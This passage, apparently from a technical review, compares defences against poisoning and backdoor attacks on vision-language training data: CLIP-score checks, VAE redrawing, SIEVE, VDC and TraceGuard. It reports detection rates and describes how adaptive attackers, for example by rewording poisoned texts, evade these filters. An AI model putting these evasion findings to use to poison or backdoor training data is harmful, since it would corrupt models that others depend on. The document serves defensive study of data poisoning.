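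The difference between the two scores may be more useful than either score alone, because an optimized change should shift one much more than the other. A filter could flag pairs whose ranks differ sharply between encoders. This needs testing, because encoders also disagree about ordinary pairs, and a change that transfers to the other encoder would shrink the difference. The filter wouldn't catch a false caption on an unaltered image, where the encoders tend to make the same mistakes.

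### Scoring a changed copy of the image

Another check is to alter the image slightly and see whether its score drops sharply, because optimized pixel changes are often fragile. Chen and colleagues, who developed the FoCLIP attack, found that converting their optimized images to greyscale cut the CLIP score by an average of 63.2%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary photographs. At those rates, an optimized image that scored 0.66 would drop to about 0.24, while a photograph that scored 0.30 would drop to about 0.27.

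Their detector flags a high-scoring image if the drop is large both in absolute terms and relative to the original score. It reached 91% on images from 25 ImageNet classes, which the paper calls accuracy in one place and precision in another. The altered images all came from FoCLIP itself, and the team adjusted the thresholds after looking at the score distributions. Chen and colleagues doubt that the method works as well on attacks that raise the score only slightly, which is all that a poisoned pair needs to pass a filter.

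If the detector wrongly flagged 9% of ordinary photographs, it would also produce about 90,000 false alarms per million images in a web dataset, which is far too many.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image and redraws it. The redrawn image keeps the visible content but loses most of the fine changes the attacker added. The full method makes ten slightly different copies, runs the downstream task on each and takes a majority vote. The paper tests it on images that Zhang and colleagues had optimized against ImageBind.

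| Processing | Altered image and attacker's text | Altered image and original image | Unaltered image, before and after processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.11 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| VAE | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

(The paper describes the last two columns as similarities to the correct label. But the unprocessed, unaltered image scores exactly 1, which only makes sense if the comparison is with the original image's own embedding.)

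For filtering, the VAE is no better than JPEG compression here, since both lower the similarity with the attacker's text to 0.12. Voting doesn't change that number, but it helped in a different test, in which an image generator made new pictures from the embeddings. A classifier recognized the correct subject in 43% of the pictures with voting, 22% with a single VAE copy and 25% with JPEG.

The VAE may hold up better than JPEG against an attacker who knows about it. When Akbarian and colleagues included the VAE in the optimization, the similarity with the attacker's text usually stayed below 0.19 after 3,000 steps, compared with an average of 0.29 for genuine pairs on ImageBind. Attackers who allowed for JPEG, however, recovered most of their success. But the team thinks the VAE works partly by disrupting the gradients that guide the optimization, and an attacker might find a search method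 that doesn't need gradients.

Redrawing is also slow. The VAE adds about 0.3 seconds per image, so DataComp's 12.8 billion pairs would take roughly 120 years on one GPU. At the speed LAION reported, ViT-B/32 could score them all in under three months.

Cleaning the image before scoring it would let Shadowcast pairs through, as a robust encoder would. Comparing the image's own embedding before and after cleaning could work better, because it doesn't involve the text. An unaltered image has a similarity of 0.93 to its VAE-cleaned version, while the averages in the table imply at most about 0.66 for an altered image. Both kinds of optimized image might therefore stand out, though Akbarian and colleagues didn't test this as a filter. The cleaning would also have to be stronger than JPEG compression, which Shadowcast's poison usually survived.

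### Comparing the text with a description of the image

A filter can also turn the image into words and compare two texts. SIEVE, from Mahmoud and colleagues, does this with a captioning model trained on 14 million relatively clean pairs. The model writes eight short captions for each image, and the filter deletes phrases such as "a photo of". A small language model then turns each caption and the alt-text into vectors, and the score is

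SIEVE = max over j of cos(S(cⱼ), S(t))

where cⱼ is a generated caption, t is the alt-text and S is the language model. Taking the highest of the eight similarities allows for the many ways to describe one picture.

This corrects some of the CLIP score's mistakes on ordinary pairs. The Sphinx photograph that scored only 0.25 on CLIP gets 0.91 on SIEVE, because the captioner also names the Sphinx. The living room beside a list of places to stay in Kaikoura falls from 0.30 to 0.12. (The two scales aren't comparable, but the order of the pairs is now right.)

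Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on the filtered data and averaged the results over DataComp's 38 tests.

| Filter | Pool of 128 million | Pool of 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 32.8 | 52.9 |
| SIEVE | 34.6 | 52.3 |
| Both scores combined | 35.4 | 54.6 |

SIEVE alone did slightly worse than the CLIP score on the larger pool, but the combination scored highest on both pools. The choice of language model matters a great deal: using CLIP's own text encoder to compare the captions gave an average of 25.9 on the smaller pool, about the same as no filter.

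SIEVE is weaker on images that contain text and on captions that name a place, because its captioner tends to describe only visible objects. Its captions also have at most 20 tokens, too few to confirm most statements in a long dialogue. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025) would suit dialogues better. It uses fuller scene descriptions and compares them with the text using a language model. Without fine-tuning, it beat other CLIP variants on Urban1k's long captions, including some fine-tuned for long captions. Like SIEVE's results, this measures image–text matching, not poison detection.

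VDC uses a vision-language model as the judge. Li and colleagues tested it on poisoned data, and across their 19 attacks it removed an average of 46.90% of the poisoned examples and 23.04% of the clean ones. Its recall was about 10 percentage points higher than the CLIP-score baseline's, but it removed five times as many clean examples.

VDC did much better than the CLIP score on some attacks, catching 89.67% of BadCLIP++ poisons compared with 26.33%. But on five attacks, including Shadowcast (14% recall) and MP-Nav (0%), it removed a smaller share of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones, so discarding data at random would have worked better.

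The Shadowcast result makes sense, because the text accurately describes what a person sees in the picture. A judge that interprets the picture the same way will find no inconsistency, and if the alteration does affect the judge, it may do so in the attacker's favour. Akbarian and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single optimized image made captioning models write descriptions the attacker had chosen.

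### Looking across the dataset

TraceGuard starts from the idea that a single poisoned pair rarely changes a model, so an attacker plants many that teach the same association. Together, these pairs form patterns that can't be seen in any one of them.

One of its measures is neighbour disagreement. For each pair, the method finds the ten pairs with the most similar images and the ten with the most similar texts. It then moves to an image neighbour and from there to a text neighbour, and repeats this in the opposite order. For an ordinary pair, both orders usually end in the same part of the dataset.

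In a small example with one neighbour of each kind, the poisoned pair shows a salad with accurate text, but the altered image's embedding is like that of a burger image.

| Pair | Nearest by image | Nearest by text |
|---|---|---|
| Burger 1 | Burger 2 | Burger 2 |
| Burger 2 | Burger 1 | Burger 1 |
| Salad 1 | Salad 2 | Salad 2 |
| Salad 2 | Salad 1 | Salad 1 |
| Poisoned pair | Burger 1 | Salad 1 |

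From Burger 1, both routes go to Burger 2 and back. From the poisoned pair, the image-first route goes to Burger 1 and then Burger 2, while the text-first route goes to Salad 1 and then Salad 2. The formula is

D(i) = ‖(PₓP_y − P_yPₓ)ᵢ‖₂

where row i of Pₓ holds the weights of pair i's image neighbours, adding up to 1, and P_y does the same for text neighbours. Multiplying the matrices combines the two steps. The poisoned pair's row has a 1 at Burger 2 and a −1 at Salad 2, so its disagreement is √2, or 1.41. The other four pairs get 0.

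A burger's embedding may still score well with a text about a salad, because both concern food. Its neighbours are more specific, so comparing them works better. At a cutoff that flags 5% of clean examples, neighbour disagreement caught 90% of Shadowcast's poisons, while the CLIP score caught 2%.

No single measure works on every attack, though. TraceGuard uses five more measures, including text-span frequency, which is how often a pair's most common phrase appears across the dataset. The table uses the same 5% cutoff.

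| Attack | Caught by neighbour disagreement | Caught by text-span frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 90% | 2% |
| MP-Nav | 75% | 0% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9% | 100% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 29% | 58% |
| BadCLIP | 16% | 28% |

The other measures check whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts, whether the reverse holds, how much similarity is lost between the two, and whether deleting one phrase makes a text fit its image's neighbours better.

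TraceGuard combines the six measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in their top 10%. It then has to decide how much to remove without knowing the poison rate. For several possible shares p, it takes the top pairs in one ranking and calculates

p × (average count inside the set − average count outside it − 2)

The method picks the top share of pairs with the highest result, provided that the average count in that share differs from the average of the rest by at least 1. Suppose the top 5% of pairs have an average count of 4 and the rest average 0.32, which gives 0.05 × 1.68 = 0.084. If the top 10% average 2.75 and the rest 0.25, the result is 0.05, so the method starts with the top 5%. A final step can replace this set with one built around a shared phrase or a sudden drop in the measured values.

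Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.44% of the poisoned examples and 5.38% of the clean ones. Its recall never fell below 90%. When models were trained on the filtered data, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. The choice of examples mattered, because removing the same number at random left BadCLIP++ with an 88.8% success rate, compared with 4.2% for TraceGuard.

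Despite the high recall, TokenSwap still succeeded 39.2% of the time, and ToxicTextCLIP's success rate didn't fall at all. For some attacks, training on the filtered data also made the model worse at normal use. With Shadowcast, accuracy on the clean task fell from 90.2% to 72.0%. Accuracy fell to about the same level when Li and colleagues removed only the detected poisons, so the drop wasn't caused by wrongly removing clean examples.

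### Where TraceGuard fails

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard works. Some evaded it only by weakening their own attack. One version of BadCLIP++ cut TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any filter fell from 87.4% to 8.1%.

Text-Guided Backdoor avoided that trade-off. Rewording the poisoned texts cut recall from 100% to 12.67%, while the unfiltered attack still succeeded about a third of the time. After filtering, the reworded attack succeeded 16.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original version. The drop in recall is clear, although success rates varied a lot between training runs.

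TraceGuard also removes data when there is no attack. It discarded 5% to 10% of three poison-free datasets and 20% of a mixture of four sources. In the mixture, it removed 41.4% of the CC3M examples but only 5.7% of those from COCO's validation set, so harmless differences between sources can look suspicious. When no set stands out, the method still removes 1%, the smallest share it considers. The removal of an example is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

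The number of poisons affects the results in ways that are hard to predict. When Li and colleagues varied the poison rate for BadCLIP++, TraceGuard found no poisons at any of the four rates tested below 5%. Yet it found all of them in the main comparison, where the poison rate was about 0.3%, judging from the other figures reported there. The variable-rate test used newly sampled datasets, which suggests that recall depends on what else is in the data. When four attacks shared one dataset, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poisons from three and almost none from BadCLIP++.

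The choice of encoder may be the biggest weakness. The main results use OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Li and colleagues repeated the detection test with four other encoders under the same settings. Their published figures, averaged over the 19 attacks, differ greatly from those for ViT-B/32.

| Encoder | Average poison recall | Recall on Shadowcast | Recall on MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98% | 100% | 100% |
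| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67% | 2% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| SigLIP Base | 28% | 100% | 0% |

OpenCLIP caught every poisoned pair from Shadowcast and MP-Nav, but it also rejected about half the clean examples. Recall on Shadowcast fell from 100% with the default encoder, ViT-B/32, to 3% with ViT-B/16. The two encoders are very similar, so the drop suggests that TraceGuard's fixed settings happen to suit ViT-B/32. The average recall of 98% is therefore a good result for one encoder, and anyone who switches to another would have to test the settings again.

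The tests also covered fairly small datasets. The largest had about 592,000 examples and took three to four hours to process, not counting the training of the final model. That scale is enough for an instruction dataset such as LLaVA-Instruct (158,000 examples), but DataComp's pool is more than 20,000 times larger than the largest dataset tested.
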